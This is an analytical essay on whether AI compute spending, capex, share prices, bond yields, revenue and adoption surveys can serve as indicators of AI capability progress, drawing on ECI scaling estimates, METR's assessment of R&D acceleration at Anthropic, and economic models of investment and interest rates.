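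The best-known scaling laws cover only the first stage of training, on text. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished. This is a serious gap for the models of 2026, because developers use reinforcement learning to teach them to reason at length. Lower loss also isn't the same as higher capability, so an index builder needs a direct estimate of how test scores rise with compute.

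Cunningham and colleagues supply one. They express it as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Because they define capability as e raised to the power of a model's ECI score, the elasticity is simply the number of ECI points per unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. A regression across the models in Epoch AI's data gives about 6.5, so

ECI gain = 6.5 × ln(growth factor of training compute)

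Doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points, and multiplying it by ten adds about 15. An index should therefore use the logarithm of compute. If a company's training compute rises by 100 units a year, from 100 to 400, the formula gives gains of 4.5, 2.6 and 1.9 points. A chart of the compute would show a straight line even though capability was growing more slowly each year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Cunningham and colleagues cite for the relationship between capability and compute, reports a lower slope. It compares models within three Meta families (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1). The models in each family share a training recipe, so differences in compute should explain most of the differences in score. The average slope is 0.168 on the paper's own scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 score 1.81 and 2.65 on that scale, and 130 and 150 on the ECI. One unit is worth about 24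 ECI points, so the average slope is about 4 points instead of 6.5. The slopes for the three families range from about 3 to 5 points.

The comparison within families is a cleaner test of the effect of compute, because models from different years differ in much more than compute. But it uses twelve models, all from one company and none recent, so its result may not hold for the best models of 2026.

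A much longer view gives compute a smaller role. Douglas and Verstyuk find that AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years while computing resources doubled about every two. Their model is

output = A × compute^0.2 × researchers^0.8

where A stands for productivity. Doubling compute alone raises output by 15%. They took the 0.2 from the share of research organisations' output that does not go to pay, and then checked it against the long-run data, where it fits reasonably well. Papers and patents measure research activity more than capability, however, and an index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from benchmark results grew much faster, doubling every two and a half to three years. Their 0.2 and the 6.5 above aren't directly comparable, because the ECI's scale is arbitrary. What the older data add is that researchers were a separate input, and a spending series for chips leaves them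 out.

### Dividing the gains between compute and algorithms

Estimates of how much recent AI progress came from more compute usually divide the gain in capability between compute and algorithms. "Algorithms" here covers every improvement, including better data, that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute.

Training compute has grown about four to five times a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At fivefold growth, their slope gives

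6.5 × ln 5 ≈ 10.5 points a year from compute.

They also use an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls to a third each year. If a threefold gain in algorithms is worth as much as three times the compute, it adds

6.5 × ln 3 ≈ 7 points a year from algorithms.

The total is about 17.5 points, which is more than the observed rise of 14 points a year in the best ECI score since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. The next table compares the 17.5-point total with two other sums.

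| Slope and growth rates | Points from compute | Points from algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of 6.5, compute × 5, algorithms × 3 | 10.5 | 7.1 | 17.6 |
| Slope of 6.5, compute × 2.5, algorithms × 3 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 13.1 |
| Slope of 4 (LLaMA families), compute × 5, algorithms × 6 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 13.6 |

Compute may be growing at the slower rate in the middle row. Globaia says that training compute grows fivefold a year, but also that it doubles every nine months, which is only 2.5 times a year. Cunningham and colleagues call the data since 2024 scarce, so outsiders can't tell which rate is right.

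The figure for algorithms is even less certain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year. At 10 times, algorithms alone would add 15 points, more than the whole observed rise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of about 6 times, with a range from 1 to 50.

The parts need not add up to the observed rise, for several reasons. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a regression across models from different years probably includes some of the gain from algorithms in its estimate for compute. Adding 7 points for algorithms then counts that part of the gain twice, which may explain most of the excess in the first row. Using the slope within model families avoids this problem and gives a total close to 14.

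That agreement is weak evidence, though. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calculates the gain from algorithms by subtracting the gain from compute from the total gain, so the two parts must roughly add up to the total whether or not the slope is right. If the true slope were 3, the method would find a larger gain from algorithms, and the two parts would still add up.

The sums also assume that algorithms help equally at every scale, so that a threefold improvement is worth the same to a small model as to a large one. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues which suggests otherwise, with gains of about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the scale of the leading models. They illustrate the consequences with an extreme case:

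capability = (the smaller of algorithms and compute) × compute

Suppose algorithms and compute both stand at 10, and capability is 100. If algorithms improve to 100 while compute stays at 10, capability remains at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better methods. If compute then rises to 100, capability rises to 10,000. That increase can't be divided between compute and algorithms, since neither would have produced it alone. Real algorithms surely aren't this dependent on scale, but to the extent that they are, it is misleading to split progress into separate contributions from compute and algorithms.

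Experiments make it even harder to separate gains from compute and gains from algorithms. When a developer uses most of its R&D compute for experiments and finds a better training method, the gain counts as algorithmic even though finding it took compute. The two-part sum also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer a question. Reasoning models use a lot of it, and it can raise their scores with no change in training.

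With these reservations, compute seems to account for about half of the gain. Its share is about 60% in the first row of the table and a little under half in the other two. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an estimate from earlier work by Whitfill and colleagues that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon, which leaves 54% for compute. Tadepalli allows the algorithmic share to range from 31% to 71%. Compute clearly matters on any of these figures, but when half of the change in capability comes from something else, we can't infer the total from the compute series alone unless that other half is steady.

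### Reading spending backwards

The relationship between compute and capability has not been steady. Epoch AI fits one line to the scores of the best models that answer without extended reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to those of the best reasoning models since September 2024. The first line rises 6 points a year and the second rises 14. At 6.5 points per unit of log compute, an extra 8 points a year would require the yearly growth factor of training compute to be about 3.4 times as large, for example 17 instead of 5. The chip data show no such increase, and sales of new computing power have grown more slowly since 2024 than they did in 2023.

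The two OpenAI models show the same change. Epoch AI scores GPT-4.5 at 137.6 and GPT-5 at 150, a gain of 12.4 points in just over five months. Cunningham and colleagues' slope implies that this gain should have taken 6.7 times the training compute, but GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5. An estimate based on training compute would therefore have rated GPT-5 as slightly less capable.

More recent evidence comes from METR, the evaluation organisation that developed the time horizon measure, which worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Tom Cunningham, the lead author of the paper on elasticities, is one of the assessment's four authors, so the two works are not independent. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to training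 and compute data, results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on this and other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times.

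The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that the change was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though this estimate is very uncertain.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason for the speed-up, but steady growth in training compute could still account for much of the original 15 points a year. Spending on compute may also support the speed-up even if training compute plays no part in it, because the AI models that help Anthropic's researchers run on chips. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, the stock of compute and its efficiency together determine how much automated research labour a developer has.

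An index could still be considerably wrong as a result. Suppose a builder had estimated the relationship between compute and capability from Anthropic's data up to October 2025, and training compute then kept growing at its old rate. The index would keep rising by 15 points a year while the measured scores rose by 29. After a year it would be 14 points too low, which is nearly a full year of progress at the old rate, and the builder could not detect the error from the compute data.

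Outsiders can't check the most important parts of METR's study, which limits how far they can rely on it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and, according to Infobae, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but he accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check. He also agreed with many of the conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

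METR lists reasons why the speed-up could be smaller than it looks. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. When METR adds other developers' models, the speed-up falls to 1.4 times. Globaia also cites writers at the publication Scheme, who attribute much of the jump to one unusually large training run and put the true speed-up between 1.2 and 1.5 times.

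On that reading, compute would be a better sign of progress than it is on METR's account. The reading is hard to reconcile with METR's confidence about training compute, but that confidence rests partly on data that only METR and Anthropic have seen. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single step is plausible only if one looks just at Anthropic's public models, and that the unreleased ones make it untenable.

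The public data from other developers are less dramatic. Epoch AI's trend line for the best reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June 2026, reaches 167.7 in early November, with a 90% prediction interval that extends up to 173.7. Globaia puts the best score that month at 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That score is at the top of the interval, but one model isn't enough to establish a new trend, and Epoch AI's scores shift by a few points whenever it refits the index.

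The fourth premise therefore fails in its strong form. The link between compute and capability changed when reasoning models arrived, and it has probably changed again at one leading developer. The indicator's builder can re-estimate the link only from test scores, which the spending data were supposed to replace or predict.

### What speaks for compute

One good argument for treating compute as a sign of progress is that it is hard to fake. A chip purchase leaves a record in both the buyer's and the seller's accounts, and a large data centre is visible from a satellite. A developer can raise its benchmark score by tuning its model to the benchmark, which is much cheaper than building a data centre. When test scores and compute suggest different conclusions about progress, the scores may be less reliable.

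Compute can also be measured earlier than capability. Construction of a data center starts long before a company can train anything there, and a capability score can't exist until there is a model to test. Even finished models may not be public. The Anthropic models behind METR's result completed training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, and were unreleased when METR reported in November. Someone who relied on public test scores would have missed them, but the chips that trained them had presumably been in the capex and sales data for some time.

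The best argument for treating spending on compute as a sign of progress is that compute limits what a developer can train, so ten times the compute lets it attempt a model it could not attempt before. If the best algorithms work only at large scale, shortages of compute would hold back algorithms as well. Cunningham and colleagues list compute for experiments as another possible bottleneck, because even a very productive researcher, human or AI, has to test ideas on chips.

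But a limit is informative only when developers are close to it. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR had no confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind several times during the study. GPT-5 seems to have been well inside the limit, since OpenAI had already trained a model with more compute. The maximum size of a training run gives an idea of what could exist, which may be much more or less than what does exist.

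### Delays and spending for show

Spending on compute is useful as an early sign of progress only if the indicator's builder knows how early it is. After paying, a company has to finish the data center, connect the power, install the chips, and train and test the model before releasing it. The delay varies from site to site, and the AI data don't go back far enough for anyone to estimate it well.

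When compute grows this fast, a mistake about the delay causes a large error in the index. If a developer's training compute grows 2.5 times a year and the builder assumes that it comes into use a year too soon, the index will be about 6 ECI points too high at a slope of 6.5, or around five months of progress at the recent rate. If power shortages or local opposition lengthen the delay, the same error appears without any change in the builder's method, because spending keeps rising on schedule while the compute arrives late.

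A different problem would arise if investors, governments or journalists came to trust spending on compute as a measure of who is ahead in AI. Companies would then have a reason to spend, or to announce spending, for the sake of appearances. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares in 2026, and a company in that position has obvious reasons to look like a leader. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a data centre was built to impress them, because it could also be a sensible purchase.

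This weakens the claim that compute is hard to fake. A company can't easily fake buying chips, but it can leave them idle or use them for work that adds little to its models. It can also announce plans for several years ahead at almost no cost and revise them later. An index based on actual purchases is therefore harder to influence than one based on announcements, and one based on chips in operation would be better still. Very large purchases are expensive enough to discourage most spending for show. The risk of such spending is greatest when the buyer can use other people's money, as AI developers largely do. Their investors' beliefs are a separate kind of evidence from what the chips can do.

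### The claim that survives

A defensible claim is that sustained growth in compute, corrected for prices and construction delays, raises the limit on what developers can train and makes further gains in capability more likely over the following year or two. This is weaker than the original claim that rising spending shows rising capability. Growth in compute is not a reliable measure of how capable the best models are now, and it is even less reliable for identifying which company has them.

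The weaker claim is most useful when growth in compute slows down. If the growth of training compute fell from fivefold to twofold a year, its yearly contribution would drop from 10.5 ECI points to 4.5 at the higher slope, or from 6.4 to 2.8 at the lower one. Capability would then grow about 4 to 6 points a year more slowly, or more if algorithms depend on scale. A forecaster would want to know this well before it appeared in test scores. But the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic corresponds to about 14 points a year, so capability could still grow faster than before despite a slowdown of that size.

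## What investment and asset prices say about expectations

A company that signs a contract in 2026 for chips that will arrive in 2028 does not improve the AI models of 2026, but it presumably expects the chips to earn back their cost. Spending on compute can therefore matter to an index in two ways, as a cause of later progress and as evidence of what the buyer expects. If the chips sit idle, their purchase is still evidence of the buyer's expectations, though it adds nothing to progress. A data centre in heavy use can train better models even if its owner built it on a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

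Investment shows what companies expect to earn, assuming they invest only when they expect a return. Suppose a company wants 15% a year on its money, and its servers lose a quarter of their value each year. It then has to earn about 40 cents in the first year for every dollar of servers. For $380 billion of servers, that is about $152 billion, and the buyers presumably think customers will pay that much. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people think from what they do with their money.

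### A productivity boom inferred from capex

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) applies this argument to the largest buyers of AI chips. Jessica Wachter teaches finance at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter works for the investment firm Point72. Their paper came out in June 2026 as a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, without peer review. They start from the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to about $380 billion in 2025, and ask how much more productive the companies' leaders must think AI has become for this spending to make sense.

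The model splits the economy into an AI sector and everything else. In each sector

output = productivity^(2/3) × capital^(1/3)

so each extra dollar of capital adds less than the one before. Firms keep investing until the last dollar only just breaks even. What that dollar earns depends on the ratio of productivity to capital, so if productivity doubles, firms have to double their capital before the last dollar is back at break-even. An outsider who sees firms aiming for 2.7 times as much AI capital can conclude that they believe productivity has risen 2.7 times.

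To reach that figure, Wachter and Wachter need the stock of AI capital before the boom. They assume that AI capital loses 25% of its value a year and that the $155 billion of 2022 only replaced what wore out, which puts the stock at 155 ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion. Total capex for 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion. In the simplest version of the model, firms jump to the new level of capital in the first year and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three. If B is the factor by which productivity rose,

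2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (B − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × B)

and B is about 2.7.

Forecasts make up three quarters of the $2,452 billion, with $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027. No company had issued formal guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year from contracts and other disclosures. The B of 2.7 therefore rests only partly on the $380 billion that the companies actually spent in 2025. The 2026 forecast has held up so far, since by October the four largest spenders together planned to spend slightly more than the paper assumed. If capex stayed at $755 billion in 2027, B would be 2.4.

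The other inputs matter about as much. With depreciation of 15% instead of 25%, the formula gives 2.2. If half of the $155 billion went to things like warehouses, and companies kept spending that amount on them every year, AI capital started from a much lower base and B is 4.4. Cheaper finance could also explain part of the rise. Wachter and Wachter hold the required return constant at 15%. If it had fallen to 10%, firms would want 22% more capital even with no change in productivity, and B would drop to 2.2.

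None of these figures measures capability. "Productivity" here is how much output the AI sector gets from its capital. It would rise if developers released better models, but also if more customers paid for existing ones.

### What the model assumes after 2027

The investment data stop in 2027, and after that the model depends mostly on assumptions. Wachter and Wachter assume that in each of 2028 and 2029 there is a 50% chance of another boom as large as the first in the following year. They choose 50% because it represents maximum uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, and they cite the very wide range of published AI forecasts.

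| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | GDP added by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5.4% | 8% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 19.7% | 19% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58.2% | 39% |

AI adds about 26% to GDP when averaged over the three probabilities. If the yearly chance were 20% instead of 50%, the average would be about 12%. Even the moderate scenario is far above the estimate of economist Daron Acemoglu, who looked at which tasks AI can do and expected a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years.

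For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter derive a 4% yearly chance of a boom from share prices. S&P 500 companies pay dividends of about 1% of their value, so if investors want a real return of 8%, they must expect dividends to grow about 7% a year. Wachter and Wachter apply the same growth rate to the AI sector in their model. This is rough because the S&P 500 covers every kind of large company and the 8% includes an assumed premium for risk.

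| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| $380 billion of capex in 2025 | Company reports |
| $755 billion in 2026 | Company forecasts, with an analysts' figure for Microsoft |
| $1,090 billion in 2027 | The economists' own estimate from company disclosures |
| $620 billion of AI capital before the boom | 2022 capex, plus assumptions about its use and depreciation |
| The last dollar of investment breaks even | Assumption |
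| Productivity rise of 2.7 times | Calculated from the rows above |
| 50% yearly chance of another boom of equal size | Assumption |
| 4% yearly chance after 2030 | S&P 500 valuation, plus an assumed risk premium |
| 5% to 58% added to GDP | Calculated from all of the above |

### Bubbles and races

The method infers what managers believe, and managers can be wrong. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter call the 2.7 figure an upper bound on the true gain in productivity. They also treat it as a lower bound on the gain managers expect, because managers who expected a profit on the last dollar invested would have to believe in an even bigger boom.

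Spending can overshoot demand in a bubble, as when telecom companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than their customers needed. It can also overshoot in a race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a market can support $500 billion of data centres and that each of five companies expects to win 40% of it. Each builds $200 billion worth, for a total of $1,000 billion. An economist who took that total as a forecast of the market would overestimate it by a factor of two, even though each company's expectation was plausible on its own. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 result by Dasgupta and Stiglitz that winner-takes-all research races lead to this kind of excess.

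They respond by repeating the calculation for each company as if it were the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity is 2.0 times for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the companies may still be planning on the same customers. Oracle's figure is measured from only $5 billion of capex in 2022, so it may mostly reflect a small participant entering the business.

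Companies may also invest less than the technology justifies, because their managers are cautious or because they are protecting a monopoly. For an index, the race between companies is probably the worse problem, since fiercer competition raises capex even if nobody has become more optimistic about AI.

### A boom that leaves something behind

Overoptimism can also be partly self-fulfilling. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2025, revised June 2026) models an economy in which AI capital takes over work that people used to do. This shifts income to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of it than workers do. Their saving lowers interest rates, which makes it worthwhile to hold still more capital. The economy can settle with either a little AI capital or a lot. Investors with accurate expectations never move it from the first state to the second, because the returns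 don't justify the build-up until much of the capital is already in place.

A temporary overvaluation can bridge the gap. Investors come to believe that AI capital earns an extra return, its price rises, and companies build more of it. When the extra return fails to appear, the belief fades:

belief = initial belief ÷ (1 + h × years)

where h is how fast investors learn. If they begin by expecting an extra 4% a year and h is 0.5 (both invented), they still expect an extra 2% after two years and 1% after six. The boom succeeds if companies have installed enough capital before the belief becomes too weak to support it. Valuations then slide back to normal and the capital stays. If they have installed too little, prices crash and the economy returns to where it started.

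A fall in AI share prices would not by itself show that the technology had failed. The internet became economically important even though share prices fell after the dot-com boom. An index that gives share prices a positive weight would drop when they fell, even if companies kept adding capital and models kept improving.

Caballero offers the model as an illustration and does not fit it to data. His example depreciation rate of 5% a year looks low for AI, since Wachter and Wachter use 25% for AI equipment. After four years without new investment, 81% of the capital would be left at 5%, but only 32% at 25%. Chips are much less durable than fibre-optic cable, so a boom in chip investment may have to last longer to leave useful capital behind.

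### An AGI probability implied by capex

In 2025 the investor David Cahn drew a bolder conclusion from the same kind of spending. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, he argued that only artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, could justify the data centres that companies were proposing for the coming decade. He asked readers to imagine one probability of AGI implied by total capital spending on data centres and another implied by scientists' reasoning. He claimed that the two were diverging because companies were spending more while well-known researchers were predicting later dates for AGI than they had before.

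Cahn calculated neither probability, and the first would be hard to calculate. Suppose a data centre costs 100 and earns 400 if AGI arrives but 60 if it doesn't. It breaks even at an AGI probability of about 12%. If it instead earns 95 without AGI, the break-even probability is under 2%. The result depends mainly on how much companies expect to earn from ordinary AI services, which outsiders don't know.

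His evidence about the science is also out of date. He took GPT-5 as a sign of slowing progress, but the best ECI scores have risen faster since reasoning models arrived. A gap between spending and expert opinion is worth noticing, but it doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

### Share prices

Share prices also reflect investors' beliefs, and they are updated daily, but different companies' shares can point to opposite conclusions. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that OpenAI's new model Astra had achieved AGI. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on the next trading day Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, a cloud company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%.

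Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that share prices reflect too many things at once. OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet listed, competition between them could keep profits low, and fear of what AI might do could drive investors out of shares. Faster growth could also lower share prices by raising interest rates. A profit of $100 ten years from now is worth $61 today at a rate of 5%, but only $39 at 10%. If the rate rose from 5% to 10%, expected profits would have to rise by 59% to keep the share price the same.

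A chip maker's share price is also a flawed indicator of AI progress, because some kinds of progress could lower it. If a laboratory found a way to train equally good models on a tenth of the chips, investors might well sell Nvidia shares.

### Why real interest rates might rise

Halperin thinks real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are a cleaner signal. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, gave the reason. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the view that prices reflect the available information.) People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later than it does now. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save either. In both cases borrowers have to offer more to find a lender. A simplified formula is

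real rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 10% and no danger give a rate of 11%. Growth of 2% with an 8% yearly chance of extinction gives the same 11%. A high rate would suggest that investors expected very powerful AI, without showing whether they expected it to go well.

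Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use standard theory to derive the prediction that long-term real interest rates would rise if investors expected transformative AI. When they first made the argument, real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

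Real rates have climbed three to four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of the rise to data-centre spending. His rule of thumb is that each extra point of growth adds about one point to real rates, so investors who expected growth of 10% a year would push rates to about 10%. Wachter and Wachter get a much smaller effect. In their model, the economy eventually grows about 7% a year on average, but the risk-free rate rises by only half a point because people are unsure when the booms will come and therefore save as a precaution.

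Other economists question whether transformative AI would raise interest rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. For example, if growth brings new kinds of goods, people may want to save for things they can't buy yet.

### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how US government bond yields (the interest rates that bonds pay at their current price) move around AI model releases. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It tracks yields on both ordinary and inflation-protected bonds from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after.

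Yields fell by an average of more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Much of the movement came before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by whether the median AGI date on the forecasting site Metaculus moved earlier, as it did around 17 releases, or later, as it did around 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, and only those falls were statistically significant.

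To see whether chance could explain the pattern, the study compared the release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the falls around the 17 releases were significant at the 5% level with windows of both 15 and 30 trading days on either side. For all 30 releases together, the falls were significant only with the 15-day window. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no clear response.

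The falls run against the prediction that good news about AI raises rates, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations:

- Investors came to expect less growth, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. In a simple model, the average release would have cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, which adds up to about 1.5 points over 30 releases. Andrews and Farboodi themselves find this surprisingly large.
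- The gains from AI go to people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to be worse off and save more.
- AI makes the rich richer, and they save a larger part of their income. This is the mechanism in Caballero's model.
- Faster growth would make US government debt safer. But the price of insurance against a US default hardly changed around the releases, which counts against this one.

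Halperin favours the first explanation and thinks investors were on average disappointed. That fits poorly with the fact that yields fell most around the releases that led Metaculus forecasters to expect AGI sooner.

The economist Caleb Maresca offers the second explanation. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in his model rises from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. His earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), used a different model, in which a household's wealth when the technology arrives determines how much AI labour it controls. In that model, the same expectations raised interest rates substantially.

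The sign is also unclear in the data. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by roughly ten basis points around the closed releases and rose by roughly ten around the open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. His sample ends in August 2025 and his windows are shorter, but a pattern that depends this much on the choice of releases is a weak basis for an index.

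### Weights when the sign is in doubt

Companies generally spend more when they expect more from AI, so it is fairly clear that higher capex indicates higher expectations. However, those expectations are about profits, and an index that already includes capex as a measure of compute would count the same dollars twice.

Real yields have a more basic problem. Economists dispute whether expected AI progress raises or lowers them, so a builder can't give them a fixed positive weight. Suppose an index averages four series on a common scale, each with a weight of 0.25, and one is the real yield on long-term bonds. If a strong new AI model comes out and the yield falls by one unit, the index drops by 0.25. A builder who accepts Maresca's later model would give the yield a weight of −0.25, and the same fall would raise the index by 0.25.

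Estimating the sign from past data would not solve this. In Caballero's model, interest rates are high while companies are building up capital and low once it is in place, so a sign that was right during the boom would be wrong afterwards. Until economists agree on what moves yields, it is better to plot them beside the index than to include them in it.

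## Deployment and efficiency as signs of progress

It is clearer which direction AI progress should move deployment than which direction it should move bond yields. When AI systems improve, more people should find them worth using, so growing use is some evidence of growing capability. It is hard to say how strong this evidence is, because surveys disagree about how widely people use AI, and use can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the models.

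### Counting firms and people

The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks, and the share using AI is probably the best-known official figure on adoption. For years the survey asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that the employment-weighted share answering yes had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, with the sharpest fall at firms with more than 250 employees.

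That same month the bureau changed the question to cover AI used in any business function. A bakery that uses a chatbot only to write its adverts could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Under the new wording, the share of firms answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

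An index builder can't simply join the series from the old and new survey questions. If the old question would have given 10% and the new one 18% in the same month, joining them would show an 80% rise in adoption even though only the question had changed. It is safer to calculate growth separately for each wording and treat the month of the change as missing.

The adoption rate also depends on how firms are weighted. If one firm with 900 employees uses AI and nine firms with 11 employees each don't, adoption is 10% by number of firms and 90% by employment.

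Other surveys show much higher levels of AI use. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a National Bureau of Economic Research survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, in which 78% of the US firms used some kind of AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports 86% adoption in a survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme and may well be keener on new tools than most.

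| Who answered | What counts as use | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, weighted by employment (Census Bureau) | AI in producing goods and services, past two weeks | November 2025 | 11% |
| US firms (Census Bureau) | AI in any business function | 2026 | 22% |
| Executives of US firms (NBER) | Any AI technology | November 2025 to January 2026 | 78% |
| Goldman Sachs programme alumni | Any use of AI | August 2026 | 86% |
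| The same alumni | AI fully integrated into core operations | August 2026 | 15% |

These levels could all be right, because each measures something different. The growth rate matters more than the level for an index, but a share can't grow past 100%. The Goldman Sachs series rose from 56% in 2024 to 77% and then 86%, so it can rise by only another sixth, however good AI becomes.

Counts of individual users have the same limit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption of generative AI at nearly 53% of the population within three years, but a person who asked a chatbot for one recipe may count as much as a programmer who works with AI all day. Hours of use are more informative. In the NBER survey, executives' own use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in a little under a year. However, 89% of firms said AI had not affected their productivity over the previous three years.

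### Revenue and tokens

Revenue and token volumes have no ceiling, and heavy users add more to them than light users do. AI developers usually quote annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A company that took in $5 billion last month has annualised revenue of $60 billion, even if it earned only $30 billion over the past year. The figure is timely, but it multiplies anything unusual in that month by twelve, so an extra $1 billion from a one-off deal would add $12 billion.

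Revenue is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens sold, so an indicator builder who wants to measure use alone might prefer token volumes. Token volumes are also a flawed measure, because the number of tokens a task needs keeps changing. A model that reasons at length before answering may use many times as many tokens as one that answers immediately. Newer models can also need fewer tokens than their predecessors. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the company's internal test of professional work while using 22% fewer output tokens. If customers gave the new model the same jobs, OpenAI's token volume would fall by about a fifth because the model had improved.

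### Tenfold revenue for every 15 points

The most direct attempt to connect use with capability comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate programming and other work. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, it compared the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer with the best ECI score. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points:

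revenue growth factor = 10^(ECI gain ÷ 15)

Turned round, this estimates capability from revenue:

ECI gain = 15 × log₁₀(revenue growth factor)

Doubling revenue corresponds to 4.5 points, and a tenfold rise corresponds to 15. Epoch AI reports a recent pace of 14 points a year, so 15 points is about 13 months of progress.

The relation between revenue and the ECI is hard to test, though it would be useful for an index because revenue figures come out often. The ECI has risen along a nearly straight line, and revenue has grown at a nearly constant rate. Any two series like that will fit each other well, whether or not they are closely related. A convincing test would need a period when capability sped up or stalled and revenue followed, and the data hardly contain one.

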